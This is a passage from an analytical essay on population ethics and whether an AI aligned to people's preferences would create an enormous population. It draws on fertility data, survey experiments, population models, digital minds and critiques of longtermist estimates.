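Hanson's argument requires parents to bear the full cost of their children, and Haredi parents don't. Cahaner and Malach report that Haredi households pay only a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households do. That arrangement gets harder to sustain as the Haredi share of the population grows and proportionally fewer others are left to pay for it. If all the growth rates in Regev and Miletzky's report held, Haredim would become a majority in about 120 years. By then Israel,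 which is roughly the size of New Jersey, would have more than 140 million people. Something would have to change well before that, perhaps the size of Haredi families or where Haredim live.

### Patient savers

Wealth can also shift towards people with particular values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that people who care about the distant future as much as the present will save more, and so come to own more of the world. Altruists might also have more children for similar reasons. If these savers start with 1% of all wealth and their holdings grow one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, they will own half after about 460 years. With a gap of five points, which is more plausible in an economy greatly accelerated by AI, it would take about 92 years.

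Saving more can mean having fewer children, however. Caplan advised worried families to have fewer children and invest the money, which would leave them with a growing share of the wealth but a shrinking share of the population. People can also be patient in pursuit of almost any goal. Forethought's essay points out that patient people may be saving for their own distant pleasure or for a misguided ideology, so a world they owned would not necessarily be more altruistic.

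The essay adds that selection may not have time to work. If people make the most important decisions about the future soon, and those decisions last, the slow effects of differences in saving and family size will hardly matter. It also describes the danger that nobody ever makes such decisions, and that evolutionary pressures determine the long-term future even if almost everyone would have preferred something else.

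### Endless growth from a limited wish

Selection for larger families need not produce anyone who wants descendants without limit. A Haredi couple with seven children may be satisfied with seven. But if every couple has three surviving children and wants no more, the population still grows by half each generation. From eight billion, it would pass a hundred billion, the size of MacAskill and Moorhouse's common-sense utopia, in about 190 years. An AI that helped each couple have the three children they wanted would soon need room for far more people, so premise 5 can fail even if premise 3 is true of everyone who ever lives.

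The desire for very many children could also spread much faster than it does now. If technology took over most of the work of pregnancy and childcare, someone like Xu Bo could have a hundred children without being a billionaire. Suppose one couple in a million did so, all their descendants did the same, and everyone else merely replaced themselves. The large families would outnumber the rest in four generations. Not all children would copy their parents, but with families that large, the group would grow quickly even if only a few did.

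Today's birth rates are therefore better evidence about the next few decades than about later centuries. Even if the Amish keep doubling every 20 years, they will number only about 1.2 million in 2056, well under 1% of Americans. If people decide by then how to use the resources that AI makes available, nearly all of them will come from populations where people usually want two children. If they put off the decision for several centuries, the people who make it may want much larger families.

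## Wanting children and wanting a populous world

People could want at least four things in very large amounts: descendants of their own, people they know and love, happy lives no matter who lives them, and more life for themselves, through extra centuries or copies. Someone can easily have enough of one and still want more of another. A father of one, for example, might be delighted to learn that humanity will someday number in the trillions. He would be a counterexample to premise 4, which treats the wish for descendants as a fair test of the wish for scale in general.

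### What one birth rate can measure

Small families are fairly direct evidence about how much people want descendants, though money, time and partners also affect family size. They are weak evidence about how much people want others to love. A couple with one child may have thirty close friends, since a friend takes an evening a month and a child takes eighteen years. Time also limits how many people someone can love. Someone who is awake for 112 hours a week and spends an hour of it with each loved one can have at most 112 of them. In a life of ten thousand years, the same person could come to love many thousands, so the wish for people to love may look satiable only because life is short.

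The wish for more happy lives in general hardly affects birth rates. Suppose a woman who will earn $2 million in her lifetime would give up $200,000 of it to double the world's population of about eight billion, provided the added people were happy. If she values each new life equally, one is worth a four-hundredth of a cent to her. Raising a child costs about nine billion times as much, based on the Department of Agriculture's estimate, which doesn't count the pregnancy or lost sleep. Her wish for a populous world will therefore have almost no effect on whether she has a second child. But if a machine could create a billion happy people for $1,000, she would use it, because she values those lives at $25,000.

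A donor could add a life for less than the cost of raising a child by paying for a stranger's fertility treatment, which in the United States costs tens of thousands of dollars per birth. Some charities fund such treatment, but mostly out of sympathy for the couple, and hardly anyone gives so that the world will contain one more happy person. That suggests few people would pay much for a single extra life. It doesn't show what they would pay for a billion, because nobody has ever been offered that many for a sum they could afford.

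Birth rates are also a poor guide to how much life people want for themselves, since a childless person may long to live forever. Surveys suggest that many people have modest wishes for their own lifespans too. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2013 about treatments that would let them live to at least 120, 56% said they would not want them and 38% said they would. Some who declined were probably imagining decades of frailty. It is even harder to ask people whether they want copies of themselves. One person might pay for a simulated copy but see no point in a second with identical experiences, while another would want as many as possible.

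### Three views about extra lives

Of the four wishes, philosophers have argued most about the wish for happy lives in general. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare, so adding good lives always makes the world better if nobody else loses. This view implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people with very good lives. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of a trillion, and any population of more than a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each has a higher total.

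Others hold that only the welfare of people who will exist anyway counts. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. This fits the common thought that a childless couple has not wronged the children they never had. John Broome pointed out a difficulty. Suppose Ann could be born to a decent life or to a wonderful one, with no effect on anyone else. If the world is as good with her as without her in both cases, the two worlds with Ann must be equally good, yet the one where her life is wonderful is plainly better. A defender can reply that the worlds with and without Ann are too different to compare, rather than equally good. Most people who find neutrality attractive also think it bad to create someone who will be miserable. Philosophers call this combination the asymmetry, and its defenders have to explain why a future person's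 misery is a reason not to create them if their happiness is no reason to do so.

A third group of views, which Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng developed in the 1980s, makes extra lives count for less as the population grows. One simple version multiplies average welfare by *n*/(*n* + 10 billion), where *n* is the number of people. Doubling the population from one billion to two raises this factor from 0.09 to 0.17, but doubling it from one trillion to two raises it only from 0.990 to 0.995. For small populations the result is close to the total view, and for huge ones it depends almost entirely on average welfare. A drawback is that in a huge, very happy world, adding many moderately happy people can be worse than adding a few miserable ones, because the larger group lowers the average more.

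Someone who wants what the total view recommends has a linear preference for happy people. Neutrality gives no reason to want more of them, and variable-value views make the preference satiable. A person could hold any of these views and have only one child.

### One more happy person

Jeff McMahan, who named the asymmetry, thought that it matched common sense. The economist Spears tested this in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (2019) by asking Americans recruited online about a happy couple with two children who are deciding whether to conceive a third. Participants saw a series of possible facts and said whether each one counted morally for having the child, against it, or not at all. One was that the child would have an especially happy life, and another was that the child's life would be so full of pain that it was not worth living.

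About three-quarters of participants counted both facts in two versions, one with 232 people and one with 186. Only 12.5% and 15%, respectively, counted the miserable life but not the happy one, the answer that fits the asymmetry. In the first version, women were 17 percentage points less likely than men to count both, mainly because fewer of them counted the happy life.

These figures probably overstate how many people would volunteer that a happy life is a reason to create someone. Among those who saw the miserable life first, 80% counted both facts, compared with 68% of those who saw the happy life first. In a further study, 426 people each judged one life, placed at random on a ladder from 0 to 10. The share who counted it in favour of having the child rose by about 5 percentage points with each step up the ladder, but the trend implies that only around half did so even for the best possible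 life. The survey also included a reminder that a fact might matter to the couple without mattering morally, which may have lowered the share. Spears thinks some people are drawn to the asymmetry at first but reject it on reflection. They may also just want to look consistent after seeing both cases.

Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, objected that confounding factors make the study invalid. One obvious possible confounder is that a cheerful child benefits the family. Spears had already tested this with another 264 people, explicitly telling half of them that everyone else would be equally well off either way, and it made no difference. Spears's *Reply to Aaron* also argues that the asymmetry conflicts with several combinations of other intuitive and well-supported principles.

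In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked people about the world instead of a couple. Their nine experiments had 5,776 American participants. In one, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, then the addition of one person living in bliss. They rated the change on a scale where 1 meant it made the world much worse, 4 equally good and 7 much better. The average rating was 5.06, compared with 3.08 for adding someone living in misery. On average, then, people thought a blissful person improved the world about as much as a miserable one worsened it. Even adding a person whose life was neither good nor bad scored slightly above 4.

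In *The psychology of population ethics*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the research, a reader objected that participants may have been thinking about the newcomer's effect on other people. Another of the experiments, with 369 participants, partly addresses this objection. Participants who imagined adding the happy person to an empty world, where there was nobody else to affect, gave an average rating of 5.64, compared with 4.74 among those who imagined adding the same person to a world of ten billion.

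Most people, then, don't seem to be neutral about adding happy people to the world. But someone can think the world would be better with another happy person in it without thinking that anyone ought to create that person. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may regard creating a happy person as good but not required, as a parent content with one child might.

### A billion people or ten billion

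The important question for premise 4 is whether people still want more happy lives when there are already a great many. Caviola and colleagues had 789 people compare pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, one with ten times the population of the other. Both had several Earth-like planets and plenty of resources, and everyone in them was equally well off. Participants rated which civilisation they would prefer to come into existence on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger).

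| Everyone's life is | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

People preferred ten thousand happy inhabitants to one thousand, but on average they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Someone who valued population logarithmically would favour the larger civilisation equally in all three pairs, because each offers a tenfold increase. Someone who valued it linearly would favour the larger civilisation more strongly as the populations get larger. The average participant instead behaved like someone with a satiable preference who also dislikes overshooting.

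Part of that dislike seems to be about size itself, since preferences for neutral populations fell in much the same way. Several participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments, despite the spare planets. When asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, the median answer was 1.5 million, roughly the population of Philadelphia. People are unlikely to want humanity to shrink to one city. The instructions didn't rule out other human populations elsewhere, so many participants may have pictured a society of a comfortable size. For the unhappy civilisation, the median ideal was 100 rather than zero, which also suggests that participants weren't only adding up welfare.

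Averages also hide the participants who matter most here. Answers to the largest happy pair were spread across the whole scale, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so many participants must have preferred the population of ten billion.

Larger populations also did little to make up for lower happiness. In another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 461 people chose between a civilisation of 1,000 people at the highest possible happiness, 100, and a larger, less happy one. They leaned towards 100,000 people at a happiness of 90, and were roughly indifferent when it was 70. When it was 50 they preferred the 1,000, even when the larger civilisation had a billion people and 500,000 times as much total happiness. Participants told to think long and hard moved towards the larger populations by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but still preferred the 1,000 to the billion. An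 AI that acted on people's considered views would have to ask what they would prefer after much longer reflection.

Other researchers have found more support for larger populations. Spears (2017), in *Making people happy or making happy people?*, reported that many participants preferred a larger population living good lives if this lowered average well-being little or not at all. Caviola and colleagues give figures from one of Spears's tasks, which compared ten billion people with "many more". When everyone had an excellent life, 46% ranked the larger population higher, and when the lives were good, 35% did. Here too, some participants commented on overpopulation.

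Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, asked 115 British participants to divide a limited budget between two groups to improve their health. In 12 of the 22 rounds, one group would exist only if the participant chose to create it, which left less of the budget for the other group. From the participants' choices, Allanson and Robson estimated that 63% of people were maximising total health and 22% average health. These percentages match counts out of 79 people, so the estimates seem to leave some participants out. More than half would create a group only if its members could reach some minimum level of health.

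Those groups had a few million members each, and Caviola's participants were also still fairly open to more people at that size, so the two results may not conflict. The tasks are too different to be sure. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, which summarizes two commissioned reviews, Reinstein calls the experiments a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone draws confident conclusions about what people in general think. Asking the same people to judge populations of a billion, a trillion and 10²² would be especially useful, since no study here specified a population above ten billion.

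### Too many people already

Polls usually ask about the Earth as it is, with its limited land and food. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of American adults said that the growing world population would be a major problem because there wouldn't be enough food and resources. Another 38% expected people to find ways to stretch those resources. UNFPA commissioned a survey in eight countries for its 2023 report on world population, and in most of them the most common view was that the world has too many people. *The long term future*, an attitude survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, also found that many respondents preferred smaller populations.

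These answers are evidence against the view that the public wants a heavily populated universe. But someone who worries about food has given a reason that applies to one planet with today's technology. Their answer would have been more informative if the pollsters had said that the extra people would live around another star and eat no food grown on Earth.

In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Spears and Geruso argue that even on Earth, the worry should now be too few people rather than too many. Most people already live in countries with below-replacement fertility, so they expect the world's population to peak at about ten billion within a few decades and then fall steeply.

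Much of Spears and Geruso's case is that people benefit one another. More people make more discoveries, and a vaccine or a better battery can benefit everyone, however many people there are. They therefore expect poverty and disease to be harder to escape if the population shrinks. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *After the Spike*, they also think depopulation would be bad for the environment. A decline that starts decades from now would come too late to help with much of the work of cutting emissions. Spears and Geruso want societies to lift the burdens on parents and carers so that the population stabilises.

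A stable population is a finite goal, and so is the world they defend. Their argument that more people would make more discoveries assumes that people do the discovering. If AI did most of the research, that reason for wanting more people would weaken, and the case would depend more on whether it is good in itself that people get to live.

On the total view, adding people whose lives are worth living makes the world better, other things being equal. Forethought applies this view to the past. If the American total fertility rate had never fallen below 4, as it did in the late nineteenth century, the United States would now have more than a billion people. Most of them would presumably be glad to be alive, so on this view the move to smaller families has arguably been an enormous loss. Forethought concedes that even utilitarians could dispute the example, since larger families might have left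 each child poorer, and a more crowded country might have admitted fewer immigrants.

Hardly anyone grieves for those missing Americans. That may be because most people don't hold the total view, or because people who were never born leave no one to miss them. Each couple who stopped at two children also accounted for only a tiny part of the difference, and none had to choose between a country of 340 million and one of a billion.

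## What an AI aligned to these preferences would do

Under premise 5, if each person wants only a few descendants, an AI that serves all of them has no reason to create an enormous population. This can fail, as the case of three children per couple showed, because each child may want children too. How large the population gets depends on family size and on whether people die.

### From small families to large populations

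Suppose an AI has cured ageing and disease, and nobody dies. To keep the sums simple, treat today's eight billion people as a single generation that has yet to have children, with thirty years between generations. If every couple has 1.6 children, each generation is four-fifths the size of the one before, and the population in billions is

8 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …),

which levels off at 8/(1 − 0.8) = 40, or five times the first generation. With two children per couple, each generation adds another eight billion people, so the population grows steadily and never stops. With three, it grows ever faster.

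| Children per couple | After 300 years | After 1,000 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6, nobody dies | 37 billion | 40 billion | 40 billion |
| 2, nobody dies | 88 billion | about 270 billion | Grows by 8 billion per generation |
| 3, nobody dies | 1.4 trillion | 16 quadrillion | Each generation 1.5 times the last |
| 1.6, people die as they do now | 0.9 billion | 5 million | Nobody |

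The last row counts only the newest generation. If people still die, 1.6 children per couple would leave a single couple after about 3,000 years, and about 32 billion people would be born in that time. The demographic study *Long-term population projections* gives a similar figure. It estimates that about 120 billion people have been born so far, and that the total will never pass about 150 billion if fertility settles below replacement.

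So the same family size can lead to 40 billion people or to none, depending on whether people die. Even modest gains in lifespan can limit population decline where birth rates are low. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares two changes for each country, an immediate rise in fertility to replacement and a fall in death rates to Japan's level. In at least 28 countries and territories, the fall in death rates would limit the decline by 2050 more than the rise in fertility would. Belarus had 9.6 million people in 2021, and the UN projects 8.4 million in 2050. It would have 9.1 million with replacement fertility and 9.5 million with Japan's death rates.

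Forty billion people is well below the hundred billion in MacAskill and Moorhouse's common-sense utopia, so if people want 1.6 children per couple, there will be enough room for a future they would call good. Two per couple would be nearly as easy to accommodate. At a hundred billion people per star, the population would need one new star system every 375 years, and the Milky Way alone has enough stars for over thirty trillion years.

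If each couple had three children, however, the population would reach 10³³ in about 3,900 years, the most people that all the stars within humanity's reach could support in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example. By then, even ships travelling at the speed of light would have crossed only a small part of the Milky Way. An AI serving these people would have to claim stars as fast as it could, much as it would for someone with a linear preference. It would still run out of room, and people would have to accept fewer children, shorter lives or less space each.

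The AI's task stays finite if it serves only people alive when it starts. But most parents would presumably want it to serve their children too, and those children would want the same for theirs.

These sums also assume that someone who lives for ten thousand years wants no more children than someone who lives for eighty. That is doubtful, because people who have children for the joy of raising them might want to do it again once the first ones have grown up. Even if nobody ever wanted more than two children at a time, couples who raised two every century would double the population every century, and it would pass eight trillion in a thousand years.

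### When children cost almost nothing

A capable enough AI could eliminate most of the time, money and physical effort that having children now takes. Robots could do the night feeds and the laundry, artificial wombs could replace pregnancy, and medicine could keep people fertile for as long as they live. If AI also did most paid work, parents would no longer give up wages to spend time with their children, and the substitution effect would disappear.

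The two model parents from the earlier calculations show how much could change as children get cheaper.

| Share of lifetime resources per child | No ceiling | Satiable |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2 | 2 |
| A hundredth | 20 | 3.8 |
| A thousandth | 200 | 5.5 |

The satiable parent's response does more damage to the argument from birth rates. This parent gains almost nothing from a fourth child, but even that small benefit is enough when the child is almost free. If the parent in the model stands for a couple, an average of 3.8 children makes each generation nearly twice the size of the last. Premise 3 would then be true of everyone, and the population would still grow until it ran out of room.

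This result assumes that each additional child adds less than the last but never makes parents worse off. Many people might stop at two or three children even if somebody else paid for everything, because they would find a fourth a nuisance. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment that varied family finances separately from the number of children, in which American women preferred two children to four. An AI also can't take over the part of raising children that parents want to do themselves. A father who wants an unhurried hour with each child every evening has time for perhaps four or five children, however much an AI helps with everything else.

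The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that technology will reverse the fall in births. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he points out that people have long predicted it would. Washing machines and disposable nappies have made raising children much less work, fertility treatment has spread, and working hours have nearly halved in many countries, yet births have kept falling.

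That is a fair warning against assuming that easier parenthood means more children. But pay rose during the same period, so each hour parents still spent on children meant more lost income, and no past invention took over pregnancy or most of the care of a small child. The record is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if nearly all the work and expense of having and raising children disappeared at once. AI could also push births down further, for instance by offering company and entertainment that people prefer to family life. Today's low fertility is therefore little help in predicting whether people would have more or fewer children without those burdens.

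### Minds that can be copied

An advanced society may add people mainly by copying digital minds rather than by having children. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider conscious minds that run on computers and that anyone with the hardware could copy exactly and immediately. As long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, someone has a reason to make another. Population growth that would take humans several centuries could then happen within a small part of one lifetime.

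Digital minds would probably also need little energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. The minds might think thousands of times faster than people, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

At such speeds, the average person's preferences hardly matter. Suppose that eight people in the world want as many copies of themselves as possible, that the copies want the same, and that hardware lets their number double every month. After two and a half years there are more than eight billion of them. Selection for large families takes centuries among humans, but here it would finish before most governments had passed a law on copying. However, Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the original person running in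 a second place.

This could happen even if nobody wanted descendants. A company might run a billion digital minds because it has work for them to do, just as farmers once had children partly for their labour. Shulman and Bostrom note that copying could continue until wages barely covered the cost of hardware, which may be far too little for a human to live on. Humans would then need some other income, such as a share of what the machines produce. And if every transfer to poor digital minds paid for more of them, no amount of money would end their poverty.

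If the AI has to serve digital minds as well as humans, the digital minds' wishes could outweigh human ones. Designers could also make those wishes very easy to grant. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. An AI that tried to satisfy as many preferences as possible could fill galaxies with such minds, though hardly any human had asked for it. A rule that it should serve only existing people would prevent this, but would also exclude digital minds created later, which might deserve to be included.

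If digital minds are possible, every human could have the future they want while most of the population is digital minds living at subsistence. Whether that future is good depends much more on how humans treat those minds than on how many children people have.

### One person in a hundred

So far we have assumed that everyone wants roughly the same thing. Now suppose that preferences differ among 100 people who each own a million units of resources. Ninety-nine of them need only 1,000 units each to get everything they want. The hundredth has a linear preference for happy people, so she values each additional unit that supports them as much as the previous one.

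If nobody trades, each of the 99 leaves 999,000 units unused, which adds up to 98.9% of the 100 million units. The woman with the linear preference uses 1%, and the other 99 people together use about 0.1%.

Idle resources are cheap to buy. If she can have them for almost nothing, she ends up with 99.9% of the total, and everyone else is as satisfied as before. Even if each of the others asks for enough to use another 1,000 units, she still gets 99.8%. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* compares this kind of trade to a millionaire who loves Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait and may come to own most of them, despite having a tiny share of the world's wealth, because hardly anyone else cares about them as much. An AI acting for all 100 people would have good reason to arrange the deal, since it makes one of them much better off and nobody worse off.

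Even without trade, premise 5 fails if each person gets an equal share of the stars. One per cent of MacAskill and Moorhouse's 10²² stars could support 10³¹ people. If only one person in a million had a linear preference for happy people, about 8,000 people today, their combined share could still support 10²⁷ people, even if the typical person wanted only two children.

Other people may want other things without limit, and they would compete for the same stars. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the general population. If one person in a hundred is altruistic, then about one in ten of the people with linear preferences is. Suppose ten of our 100 people have linear preferences, and only one of them wants happy people. If the ten split the idle resources equally, she gets about 10% of the total, and the other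 nine get about 90% for their own purposes.

She might still make a deal with some of them. A collector who only wants to own galaxies may not mind if people live in them. But Forethought doubts that linear preferences will usually be this compatible, because each probably requires a very specific use of resources.

### If the majority objects

The 99 people in the example didn't care what happened to the resources they left unused, but real majorities may. In the experiments by Caviola and colleagues, the average participant slightly preferred a civilisation of one billion happy people to one of ten billion. People with that preference might refuse to sell their unused resources, or want the AI to stop the woman from using her own million units.

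An AI could try to weigh the objections against her wish, but that requires a common scale. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a person's choices show which things they want more than others, and by how much, but not whether they want something more than somebody else does. One crude solution is to score each person's worst outcome 0 and their best 1. Filling the universe then moves the woman from about 0 to 1. If emptiness accounts for 2% of what each of the 99 others cares about, together they lose 99 × 0.02 = 1.98, which is more than she gains, so the AI leaves the universe empty. If it accounts for 1%, they lose 0.99, and the AI fills it.

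| How the AI decides | Filled if the 99 don't care | Filled if emptiness is 2% of what they care about |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their share, no trade | 1% | 1% |
| Cheap trade | 99.9% | 1%, or more if some owners sell |
| Greatest total on the common scale | 99.9% | 0% |
| Majority vote | Depends on the proposal | 0% |

Trade could fill the universe even when the total on the common scale favours leaving it empty. An owner who sells gets the whole payment but suffers only a small part of the harm, because the other 98 people dislike the crowding as much as the owner does.

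The result of a vote is harder to escape. Forethought warns that a majority could ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly, and compares this to most rich countries' laws against psychedelic drugs. Such a ban would deny the woman nearly everything she wanted without benefiting or harming the 99. If the 99 are indifferent, the result depends on who writes the proposal. They might approve her request for the unused stars, or vote to keep all of space as a nature reserve because that sounds nice.

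Keeping groups with different preferences far apart could help. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority holds the total view. The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies within reach, of which there are about 20 billion, so each group gets nearly everything it could hope for. This works if the majority dislikes only nearby crowds, but it doesn't help people who object to a crowded universe as such.

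Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who cares about happy people everywhere is an easy target, because an enemy can threaten to create miserable ones. Suppose people end up using 1% of all resources to carry out such threats. The future loses about two percentage points of its value if misery counts as much as happiness, but it is worse than nothing if misery counts a hundred times as much. The 99 satisfied people can still easily get a good future, as long as nobody aims the threats at them. Whether the woman gets one depends on whether trade is legal, whether her neighbours object, and whether anyone can enforce a ban on extortion.

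### Where the extra money goes

A single person can contain the same mixture as the group of 100. Suppose someone's utility in a year is

ln *x* + *y*/1,000,000,

where *x* is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and *y* the number they spend on making the world better. An extra dollar on themselves adds 1/*x*, which is more than a millionth until *x* reaches a million. So they give nothing away on an income of $50,000, and nothing on $900,000 either. On $10 million they give away 90%, and on a billion they give away 99.9%.

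In its argument from abundance, Forethought says that people who control advanced AI could be millions or even billions of times richer than anyone is today. Wants that are quickly satisfied would then take up a tiny part of their wealth, and nearly all the rest would go to whichever want is slowest to be satisfied, even if that want is now too weak to notice.

Forethought thinks this is a good argument about where the resources will go, but a much weaker one for expecting them to go to altruism, because selfish wants can be linear too. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might want to own galaxies for the sake of owning them, or to have more shrines to themselves than a rival has. Only some of these wants, such as the one for copies, would lead to a large population, so we can't tell from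 abundance alone whether premise 5 is true.

Billionaires are the closest thing to a test of the formula, and they give away much less than it implies. Someone with $1 billion earning 5% a year has an income of $50 million and, under the formula, would give away 98% of it. Forethought estimates the total wealth of the world's billionaires at around $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at the same rate. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. Across the whole population, richer people don't seem to give a clearly larger share than others, and within rich countries they may give a smaller one.

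The 6% figure may understate billionaires' generosity, because they reinvest most of their income. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that giving makes up perhaps 20 to 50% of what they spend. Some of the reinvested money will also go to charity later, as Bill Gates intends his to. But keeping a fortune also gives its owner control of companies and a place in the wealth rankings, and selfish desires for such things may never be satisfied. Forethought takes the figures as weak evidence that much greater wealth won't greatly raise the share that people spend on others. That seems right, though even 6% of the reachable universe would be more than enough to support an enormous population if the donors wanted one.

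On this argument, it also matters when people strike a bargain. While people are still fairly poor, most of their wants are quickly satisfied, and an agreement that guarantees everyone comfort and a long life gives them nearly everything they want. Once they are rich, they already have those things and still want more of something they can't get enough of, so they would be much harder to satisfy. An early agreement could therefore make it easier to reach a future that everyone accepts, although people might later regret having given up their share of the stars for so little.

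### Room that nobody fills

Estimates of how many people will live in the future often start from how many could. Two lines of research based on population models challenge this approach.

Alexandrie and Eden examine the common claim that preventing extinction is far more important than preventing any smaller catastrophe. The claim depends on survivors having enough children to bring the population back to the size it would otherwise have been. Alexandrie and Eden test this assumption in three models, supposing that half the population suddenly dies while farms and factories survive.

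If half the population died, the effect on later births would depend on what determines family size. In a Malthusian model, resources limit how many children people have. The survivors would have twice as much land each, so they would have more children until the land was full again. If social norms determine family size, the survivors would have as many children as they would have had otherwise, and the population would stay 50% below its old path. In the Barro-Becker model, the survivors would be richer, which encourages births, but scarce labour would also raise wages, which has the opposite effect.

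Alexandrie and Eden's calibration of the third model suggests that the population partly recovers from a catastrophe that kills less than about 13% of people. After a larger one, the long-run loss is greater than the initial loss. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a forum summary of the published version, reports that this amplification is strongest when about 35% die, with a long-run loss just under 2.4 times the initial one, or more than 80% of the population. Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on the exact figures.

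A war that killed half of all people and destroyed half of all capital would leave wages and wealth per person unchanged, at least if production scales in proportion to its inputs. Parents would then have no economic reason to change the number of children they have. The population would stay half as large as it would have been without the war, however much empty space there was.

An AI that opened up the galaxy would not necessarily fill it with people. More room leads to more people only in the Malthusian model, the one that fits modern birth rates worst. Parents who follow a norm of two children will have two even if they have a thousand times as much land. By their own standards, they need very little for a good future. If Malthusian conditions came back, people would fill whatever space the AI opened up, and a good future would depend on how well off they still were when the space ran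 out.

Alexandrie and Eden think those conditions might return, either because selection favors larger families or because AI makes machines multiply until energy or land runs short. They also doubt that today's models will hold indefinitely if people can clone themselves or upload their minds.

Thorstad complains more broadly that writers on the long-term future confuse how many lives a region could support with how many it is likely to contain. He cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill that the Milky Way could support 10²⁵ lives a century, for a total of 10³⁶. But Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project only 20 to 30 billion future lives if fertility is 1.66 births per woman.

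Thorstad makes the same point using a model by Christian Tarsney that rests on very optimistic assumptions about technology. Tarsney assumes that settlers spread out from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light and fill each region as they reach it. Thorstad argues that people on a newly settled planet with plenty of land have little reason to leave. If each colony waits a thousand years before sending settlers to the next star, about five light years away, the frontier moves twenty times more slowly, and the volume of space settled by any given date is 8,000 times smaller. Under Tarsney's assumptions, an extinction risk of 1.34% a century was low enough for a programme to prevent extinction to do more good than one that improves health today. With the slower settlers, the risk has to be below about 0.145%.

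The journal *Ethics* published a later version of the paper as *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (Thorstad, 2024). The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog disagrees with it in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), and mentions 10⁵² as an example of how many people the future could hold. Numbers that large make averages a poor guide to what will probably happen. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of 10³⁶ future lives and otherwise there will be 30 billion, the average is about 10³⁰, but the likely number is 30 billion. Someone with a linear preference should care about the average, but the likely outcome matters more for working out what an AI serving ordinary people would probably do.

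The figure of 30 billion is also doubtful, because it assumes that people keep dying and that children keep costing about what they do now. With the same birth rate and no deaths, more than 30 billion people would be alive at once. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of these calculations and thinks they might behave quite differently. Digital minds programmed to value expansion would be far more likely than humans to fill much of the available room. The size of the future population would then depend on what their makers wanted, and those makers might be a handful of people or a single company.
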